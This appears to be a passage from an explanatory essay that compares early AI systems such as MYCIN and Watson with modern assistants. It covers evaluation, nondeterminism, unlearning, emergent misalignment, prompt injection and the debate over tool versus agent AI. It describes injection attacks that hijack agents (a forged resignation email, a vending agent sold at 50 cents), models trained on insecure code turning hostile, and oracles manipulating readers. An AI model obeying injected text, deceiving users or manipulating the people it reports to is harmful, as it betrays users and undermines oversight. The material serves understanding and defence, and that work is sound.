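MYCIN's team could also repair the mistakes it found. The command that displayed a rule to physicians began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a more elaborate aid that let a medical expert who couldn't program find and fix a fault in the rules.

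In Davis's example, MYCIN had concluded that a patient's infection was due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS then went back through its record of the consultation:

1. Rule 184 had suggested *Pseudomonas*, partly because MYCIN hadn't worked out which family the organism belonged to. The expert approved of the rule but said that MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae.
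2. Two existing rules could have identified that family, but neither applied to this patient. The expert thought both were correct as they stood.
3. A rule was therefore missing, and TEIRESIAS asked the expert for one that would identify the family in this case.

The expert typed a rule in English. TEIRESIAS misread it at first but printed its interpretation for approval, so the expert could correct the error. The program also proposed an extra condition that most similar rules contained. The finished Rule 383 gave evidence of strength 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae if the patient had a primary bacteremia, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism had entered through the gut.

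TEIRESIAS reran the consultation, and all three errors had disappeared. Rule 184 no longer applied, and another old rule now used the family to suggest the two missing bacteria. The system also recorded who wrote the new rule, the date, the patient whose case prompted it, and the reason for it.

Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so the example shows how the method works but not how often it would succeed. The rerun also covered only one patient. Rule 383 could have made MYCIN's advice worse for other patients, and the team would have had to run more cases to find out.

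### Two narrow systems that were hard to keep safe

Side effects of this kind became a serious problem in larger rule bases. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that XCON had about 6,200 rules, that roughly half of them changed every year, and that the system was becoming harder to change. A person could read any single rule, but that was little help in predicting how a new one would interact with thousands of others.

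IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows that a system with a narrow subject can still give bad advice. In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz reported in the health publication STAT that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one case, the system suggested a treatment that included bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warned against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York hospital that helped train the system, said the recommendation was part of testing and did not involve a real patient.

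According to the same report, IBM had trained the system on a fairly small number of invented patients, with treatments chosen by a few specialists at that one hospital. Yu and colleagues had used outside judges because experts in one place share habits. Even so, because the product had a declared purpose, cancer specialists knew what it was supposed to do and could recognise a dangerous recommendation.

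### Why nobody can test an assistant on everything it does

*The Problem of Evaluation* advises designers to state at the start how they will measure a program's success. The maker of a general assistant can do this for some uses but not all, since users keep thinking of new ones.

The usual way around this is to test a random sample, but detecting rare mistakes takes a very large sample. If a system answers n randomly chosen questions without a dangerous mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 questions answered without one. A product that passed this test and answered a billion questions a day could still give as many as 10,000 dangerous answers in that time.

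The calculation also works only if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. Yu and colleagues could check this for meningitis by covering its main types. Nobody has a similar list of types for everything people ask an assistant, and the mix of questions changes from month to month.

This is an unusually clear capability loss. A program that can take on tasks its makers never thought of will do things they never tested. But the argument applies only to the program's whole range of uses. A hospital could repeat the 1979 study with a current language model restricted to meningitis, and the result would be as informative as it was for MYCIN. A company that promotes a general chatbot for medical questions without running such studies can't use the model's generality as an excuse.

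### How long a test result lasts

A test result applies to the model that was tested, and companies replace their models quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and estimated how much of the effect was left at the end of that period. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less remained.

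Researchers classed 22 findings as expired, 17 as weakened, eight as persisting and three as stronger. For example, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied in a 2023 study were fake, whereas the newest models rarely invent one. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that effects lasted about 16 months on average. The shortest-lived, a habit of overthinking simple arithmetic, disappeared in about six weeks, while a stereotype about Black women lasted more than three years.

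Most of this is good news, because the expired findings were mainly about failures that no longer occur in newer models. One of the three findings that grew stronger is less welcome, because models that act as judges increasingly favour their own output and many researchers now use models to grade other models.

Reassuring results could expire in the same way, and a company that relied on an old one would have no warning. Queen and Zou mostly retested failures, so their figures don't measure how often this happens. Their classification also depends on trend lines, and an effect can count as expired while remaining strong in some models.

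Published research has trouble keeping up with new models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models, and the median age of the models was 474 days when the results appeared online. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

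Often nobody can repeat the original test either. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an attempt to re-query all 15 models named in the study. By mid-July 2026, ten were no longer available from the service the researchers had used. The researchers could still check much of their analysis, but only because they had saved the models' raw outputs.

MYCIN's evaluation also applied to a single version, and its team added rules constantly. But they could list exactly which rules had changed since the test and rerun the old cases. A company can also rerun old cases on a language model if it keeps the old version, but a list of the weights that changed would be useless to it.

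### Why the same question gets different answers

MYCIN gave the same advice whenever a physician entered the same facts, until somebody edited a rule. An assistant may answer the same question differently a minute later. This makes the assistant harder to test, because one correct answer doesn't show that the next will be correct.

Much of the variation is deliberate. The software usually picks the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, about three runs in ten will begin with "no", and the rest of the answer will follow from that. Developers can adjust this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the software squares each one and rescales them to add up to 100%, which makes "yes" 84% likely. At 0, it always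 takes the most likely token.

Answers can still vary at a temperature of 0 because of how servers do arithmetic. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

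In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on a large open-weight Qwen model. They sent it the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. After the team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

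In that experiment, batching caused all the variation that remained once sampling was off. Outsiders can't separate the two causes in a commercial assistant, because they control neither the sampling nor the batches. The experiment does show that a model of this kind can be fully repeatable, though the team's repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26 for one set of requests. For casual conversation, a company can reasonably choose speed over repeatability.

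Updates to the model can change answers more drastically. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Someone who used "GPT-4" without specifying a version would have switched versions without choosing to.

Users often suspect companies of quietly making a model worse after its launch. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, tested one of Anthropic's models for this. The blogger first asked it 2,336 questions four times each, and it got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. The daily test then used 78 questions that the model sometimes missed, because accuracy on these would shift most if the model changed slightly. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and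 57.1% in the last ten, and differences this small could be due to chance. The questions came from mathematics, science and similar subjects with fixed answers, so the test couldn't have detected a change in the model's manner or its political answers.

Those other changes are harder to study afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a person asking ChatGPT whether they can vote in their state's primary election. The answer may differ from the previous month's, and researchers usually have no way to find out later what voters were told.

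The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tried to keep such a record for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It put questions to leading assistants every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and only a handful of cases showed clear inconsistency. More often, the assistants presented the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A model can make this mistake consistently, so repeatable answers are useful to a tester but aren't necessarily right.

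*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested repeatability on easy questions. The exam, which Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every version in a family right on every attempt.

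If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 16 answers right, across four attempts at each of four versions, only 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) is too pessimistic in concluding from this that the best model still fails about one easy question in 13. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts, and a single error anywhere in a family counts as failure.

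Silent updates are the clearest example here of a product decision. A company can announce each change, give every version a date, and let customers stay on an old one. OpenAI already offers developers dated versions of many models. Keeping old models running costs money, and a company may need to withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous, but it can still announce the change in either case. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version indefinitely.

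### Removing a fact from a model

MYCIN's makers could delete a rule, and a search company can delist a page, but a fact in a language model is hard to remove on its own because it is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes.

Unlearning methods aim to remove knowledge from a trained model. A simple one reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training on other text to preserve the model's other abilities. Afterwards the model usually fails questions about the targeted subject, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

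In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the others. The retraining contained no clue to those other facts, so any that came back must have survived in the model. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on them.

Developers often store a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and this ordinary step can undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that models trained to forget while protecting their other abilities retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. Storing the numbers in four bits each raised this to 83%. The unlearning had changed the numbers so little that rounding erased much of the change.

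Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had better results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first applied unlearning to a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy to imitate its answers. The copy learned the abilities the model still showed, but not those that unlearning had merely suppressed. It resisted retraining about as well as a model built from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. Using that much computing power on a commercial model would be closer to rebuilding it than repairing it. The experiments also used small models.

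Companies therefore tend to patch the product around the model. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. The block prevented ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but also from saying anything true about anyone called Brian Hood.

Makers seem to have lost the ability to precisely delete anything a model has learned in training, but they can still limit how much depends on that ability. If an assistant takes its facts about living people from an index of documents, its makers can remove a false one the same day, as with a search engine, provided the model doesn't fill the gap with something it learned in training.

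### Small changes with wide effects

Rule 383 changed three conclusions about one patient, and Davis could explain each of them. Further training, by contrast, can change a language model in ways not obviously connected to the training material.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions about other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

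The flawed code alone did not cause the hostility. In a second version of the training data, the assistant supplied the same code, but the user had explained that they needed insecure code for a class on security. A model trained on this version showed no such hostility. The first model probably learned the general traits of an assistant that would deceive a user, and applied them everywhere.

Later work suggested that the effect was not limited to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, with up to 40% of answers affected. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers chose harmful training material on purpose. A company would try to avoid such material but could include some by accident, for instance if a collection of worked examples contained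 many careless answers on one subject.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a partial remedy in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with immoral characters in its training text and became stronger in the misaligned models. Training these models on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour, even when the examples covered a different subject from the training that had caused the misalignment.

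That helps when the maker knows something is wrong, but it also means a correction to an assistant's medical advice might affect how it writes code or responds to an angry customer. MYCIN's team could rerun its old cases after a change and cover most of what the program did. An assistant's maker can rerun old tests too, but an unexpected change may turn up in a use that none of them covers.

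## Text that was read as data and never as instructions

Text that an assistant reads while answering a question can also change its behaviour, without further training. If a web page contains a request addressed to the assistant, the assistant may carry it out, even though the user never asked for it. Search engines and Watson also processed documents written by strangers, but nothing in those documents could give the programs a new task.

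### How older systems handled documents

If Google's 1998 prototype had indexed a page with the sentence "Stop searching and write a poem", it would have added an entry for each word and continued indexing. Watson's scoring programs likewise only turned passages into numbers. Programmers had written every step of both processes in advance, so a document could not add new ones.

Site owners could still push a misleading page up the search rankings, and a false statement in one of Watson's encyclopedias could raise the score of a wrong answer. But the user got the same kind of output as always, a list of pages or an answer to the clue.

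Other computer systems have failed to keep data and instructions apart. Many websites build commands in SQL, a database language, by inserting a visitor's text into a template. If that text is valid SQL, the database may run it. Programmers call this SQL injection, and it has been around for nearly 30 years, according to David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites because programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

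### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In an assistant with web search, the sequence includes the maker's rules, the user's request and the text of any page the software has retrieved. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them.

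Post-training makes this a practical problem because a model that has learned to follow requests can follow one anywhere in the sequence. An SQL attack has to follow SQL's exact grammar, whereas someone can phrase a request to an assistant in endless ways.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a bakery's web page. The page gives the opening hours and prices, followed by a line asking any AI assistant to describe the bakery in rhyme. The model's input contains two requests, and the model has to work out from context that it should follow only the user's. If it follows the page's request as well, the user gets a rhyming summary and may never find out why. This is prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly treats text in a document as an instruction. An extractive reader given the same page could at worst have copied out the line about rhyming.

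The assistant can't avoid the problem by ignoring every instruction in a document. If the same user asks for help following the bakery's bread recipe, the assistant should use the recipe's instructions. Whether a sentence is data or an instruction depends on what the user wants, so software can't always label it correctly in advance.

A rhyming summary is harmless, but some people put instructions in text for their own gain. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications, one of which contains a request to approve the applicant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing. A user asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

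### How often attacks succeed

The most detailed recent figures come from a test that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI companies. It includes 37 scenarios in which an agent could do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, choosing ones that had worked on many models.

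Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that an attacker succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it controlled a computer through its screen, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%.

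The comparison between companies isn't perfectly even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking filters but without Anthropic's specific protections against prompt injection. It tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra protections. The filters sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model, but this barely changed the success rate.

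Results on such tests also depend heavily on which attacks they include. The Decoder gives an earlier 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. That rate was 4.8% in the September results, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The use of the filters had also changed, but newer attacks probably account for much of the increase.

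Human competitors may also miss attacks that a machine would find. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models. Training rewarded this model when an attack worked, and rewarded the models it attacked for resisting and finishing their original task. In a copy of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

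OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. A direct injection is part of the conversation, while an indirect one arrives in a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Indirect attacks matter more for an assistant that looks things up, and they succeed more often. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) notes this gap for GPT-5.6, and it persisted in the next generation. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, or about 29 failures per 1,000 indirect attacks (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

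These rates are far below those at the start of the year. VentureBeat reports that in February, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards. Even with safeguards, an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 57.1% chance of success. In a restricted coding task, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so the setting can matter as much as the model.

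An average attack success rate can make users look safer than they are. A rate of 0.1% could mean that each attack works once in 1,000 attempts, or that one attack in 1,000 works every time. An attacker who finds an attack that works every time can use it on everybody. Anthropic similarly points out that one email sent to 1,000 inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Whether anyone can eliminate it

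In December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He recommended that designers treat the model as "inherently confusable", assume that an attacker may gain control of any tool it can use, and limit the damage with ordinary software. He suggested that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

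Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. The company expected to make attacks harder and more expensive, but conceded that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

In 2026, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is too little evidence for The Decoder's suggestion that it might have solved the problem for browsers. If each scenario counts as one random trial, no failures in 129 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also don't choose at random but keep looking until they find something that works. OpenAI reported in July that it kept finding new threats that could break existing models as it put more computing power into its attacking model.

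The low rates don't refute the assessments from 2025, which were about guarantees. Tests of a language model can only show how it handles the attacks they include, while separating instructions from data in a database query also blocks attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Training models to rank instructions

Companies mainly respond by training models to rank the sources of their instructions. The model maker's rules come first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's requests. Text from web pages and tools comes last and shouldn't count as an instruction unless the maker, the business or the user has asked the model to follow it. Training presents the model with many conflicts between these sources and rewards it for obeying the higher-ranked one.

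OpenAI tested this on GPT-5 Mini. The model's score for obeying the right source rose from 0.84 to 0.95 when the maker's rules conflicted with the user's request, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when the business's instructions did. It stayed at 0.86 when the maker's rules conflicted with the business's instructions. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed. OpenAI reported no capability regressions, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A company could reasonably accept declines this small.

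*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over, so its size is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it.

The ranking is also learned, so it can fail like any other learned behavior. It makes the model much more likely to treat the bakery's line about rhyming as part of the page, but doesn't prevent the line from influencing the output.

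### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Other repairs build the separation between data and instructions into the software around the model, since the model itself can be fooled. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published one of the first major designs of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the venue in Anna's latest email and send it to Ben. The first model receives only this request and writes a three-step program: fetch the email, extract the venue, and send the venue to Ben. Ordinary software runs the steps. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the venue. If the email contains a request to send Ben's messages to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it can only return the wrong text as the venue, because the program set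 the steps and the recipient before the email was read.

The software also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block a step that would, for example, send a private file to an address taken from a stranger's message.

This restores much of the protection the older systems had. A hostile email can still make the answer wrong, as a false encyclopedia entry could with Watson, but it can't add a task. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

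A later design extends the idea to groups of agents that pass work to each other. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against the design in one test. In another, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system that protected each agent separately.

Averages like these don't show which tasks the agent can no longer do. CaMeL's first model can't plan for a request such as "do what Anna asks in her email", because it never sees the email. People will want agents for many jobs like this, where the next step depends on the contents of a document.

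A stricter rule, which David C calls attractively simple, reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record.

### One channel for everything, and what makers connected to it

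No known language model with a modern assistant's abilities separates instructions from data as reliably as a database can. This loss of capability has the same origin as much of the model's usefulness. A program that can act on any request in ordinary language, including one in a manual or a recipe, has to interpret the text of those documents.

The model has lost this property, but a developer can still restrict the product built around it. If an assistant can only pick an organism from a fixed list, a hostile page might make it pick the wrong one but couldn't make it do anything else. A hospital could let its assistant read only guidelines that its own staff had approved. The original ChatGPT couldn't browse the web, so a stranger's page could reach it only if a user pasted it in.

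Connecting such a model to open web pages and private accounts was a product decision. Anthropic explains that a browser increases the risk because every page, advertisement and embedded document may contain malicious instructions, and the agent can take many actions if it follows them. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that security researchers soon showed they could manipulate its agent through an online document. OpenAI had been building defences long before the launch, so it released the product knowing about the danger. Two months afterwards, it wrote that the agent "expands the security threat surface".

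OpenAI had a good commercial reason to give its agent access to both the open web and private accounts, since an agent that can read someone's email is more useful than one that can't. But many tasks don't need both. OpenAI recommends running the agent logged out when a task doesn't require the user's accounts, and leaves that choice to the user.

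## Answering without acting

A hostile web page can do much less harm through a program that only prints text, because a person has to decide to act on the text. The older systems mostly worked this way. MYCIN recommended drugs but couldn't order them, so a physician who distrusted its advice could prescribe something else. Google's 1998 prototype returned pages, and the user decided what to do with them.

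Watson came closer to acting because it pressed a buzzer and bet money, but it did so only within a game. The terms of the challenge required it to play without searching the live web. Ferrucci and colleagues explain that IBM used the web beforehand to expand Watson's document collection. Software started with chosen documents, found related web pages, split them into self-contained passages, and added the most informative passages to the collection.

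This isolation was a condition of the contest, not a safety measure. Some other question-answering systems of the time searched the live web. OpenEphyra, which IBM tested for comparison, had answered 45% of one set of competition questions by doing so.

### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even very capable AI could leave action to people. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised a research organisation that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make those goals safe. Karnofsky thought the organisation had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

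A tool and an agent can both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky argued that they could leave out the action. Watson, for instance, could have displayed its best answers with their scores instead of speaking one. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because nearly all existing software could.

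Karnofsky also answered three objections. The first was that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims, and thought programmers could make such a process stop after a fixed number of rounds and yield another tool. The second was that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that a tool could recommend what to collect, or use a few simple actions that its makers had approved in advance. Finally, some people had told him that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution and should be stopped with security measures. This was his weakest reply, since it assumed that most people would see building agents as reckless.

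Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that summarising a plan for a person is much harder than it sounds. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might be unable to check that it would work.

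Programmers could require a program to give explanations that people understand, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person. If it scored explanations by their outcomes, the highest-scoring one might be a false one that led the user to do what the program counted as good. Google Maps avoids this problem because nobody scores its routes by the driver's reaction, but modern assistants have it because preference training rewards them for responses that people like.

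Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that give advice because those are the ones they interact with.

### Influence through answers

Researchers use the term "oracle" for a superintelligent system designed only to answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that an oracle's advice may change the outcome it is about. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

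Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs to limit this influence. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating the reader. Its forecast for the bank would describe what would happen if there were no forecast. A low-bandwidth oracle can transmit only a little information, such as a choice from a short list. Like MYCIN with its list of organisms, it can't write a report.

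Isolation is only a partial protection. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed it at length in 2012, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* cites them for the point that isolation guarantees little if the oracle's aims conflict with its users'. LessWrong summarises the same work as cautiously concluding that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act. The two summaries are compatible, because an oracle could be the safer option and still be unsafe.

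### The argument that agents win

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents even if the tools were safer, partly because people are slow. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. If approval takes a tenth of the time, the limit is a factor of ten. As programs get faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and removing the person becomes more attractive.

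The person may also stop contributing anything. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to examine, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult a database or the internet. It can also choose to do nothing except answer, so in principle it should do at least as well as any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after it played against itself.

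The case for letting systems act depends heavily on what counts as an action. Branwen counts a network's choices of which part of an image to concentrate on and which examples to learn from, and AlphaGo's practice games took place inside computers. None of these actions affects anyone outside the computer. These examples give good reason to let a system control its own computation, but they are little evidence on whether it should be able to send email.

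### The case for stopping at answers

Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) accepted that agents would have a competitive advantage but drew the opposite conclusion. Byrnes argued that however safe a design is, somebody will always be able to gain an advantage with a less safe one, so at some point people have to agree to stop. He thought the best place to stop was at systems that only answer questions, because a rule that advanced AI may "output pixels onto a screen" and do nothing else would be simple enough for outsiders to check. A rule limiting an agent's impact would be much harder to enforce.

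The rule is clear enough to settle ordinary cases. When a reader asked whether Siri would count as an agent if it could call an ambulance, Byrnes replied that it would. Another reader objected that a person can remain formally in charge without making much practical difference. Byrnes also assumed that somebody had already built an oracle that answers honestly, an assumption Yudkowsky doubted. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the essay had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

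According to Branwen's summary, Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that tools that each cover a narrow subject would win in the market despite the benefits of agency.

Karnofsky had meanwhile become much more worried about AI. He had assumed that experts had good reasons not to worry about its risks, probably including the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded instead that no established field had the relevant expertise. This left open whether tools were safer than agents.

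### From a list of commands to a whole computer

OpenAI's first steps towards models that could act were close to what Karnofsky had described. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 a short list of commands for searching Bing, following links, scrolling, finding or quoting text on a page, going back, and stopping. The software ignored anything else the model wrote while browsing, so the model could read the web but couldn't fill in a form.

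Nakano and colleagues wrote that without this limit, a model might submit a form to edit Wikipedia and create a convincing reference for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning might then reward this. They considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low. WebGPT had no confirmation step, but its few commands made one largely unnecessary.

In March 2023, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, including Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* explains that plugins could act for users at their explicit request. Testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. Dan Hendrycks, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, warned in the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world where humans were "out of the loop".

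OpenAI put tighter limits on the two plugins it ran itself. The browser could request pages but not submit forms. The code interpreter ran the model's programs in an isolated environment with no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking internet access made the interpreter less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

Anthropic went further in October 2024 with a feature called computer use. Software sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet screenshots, and the model replied with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. A plugin limits a model to the operations its maker has defined, but a model with a mouse and keyboard can operate almost any program, so one wrong click could delete a file or change a setting. Anthropic called the feature experimental and error-prone. It advised developers to run it on a separate virtual machine and have a person confirm any action with real consequences,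 but developers had to set up both safeguards themselves.

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which carried out tasks for consumers using a web browser on OpenAI's servers. It could order the wrong groceries or email the wrong person. OpenAI therefore trained it to ask before it placed an order or sent a message, and to hand control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Operator also declined some tasks, such as bank transfers, and required the user to supervise it closely on sensitive sites.

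ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It combined Operator's browsing with OpenAI's research tool and a command line, and users could connect accounts such as Gmail. A single task could involve both private messages and the open web, which gave attackers more to exploit through prompt injection. The agent still asked for approval before purchases and similar steps, and users could interrupt it or take over.

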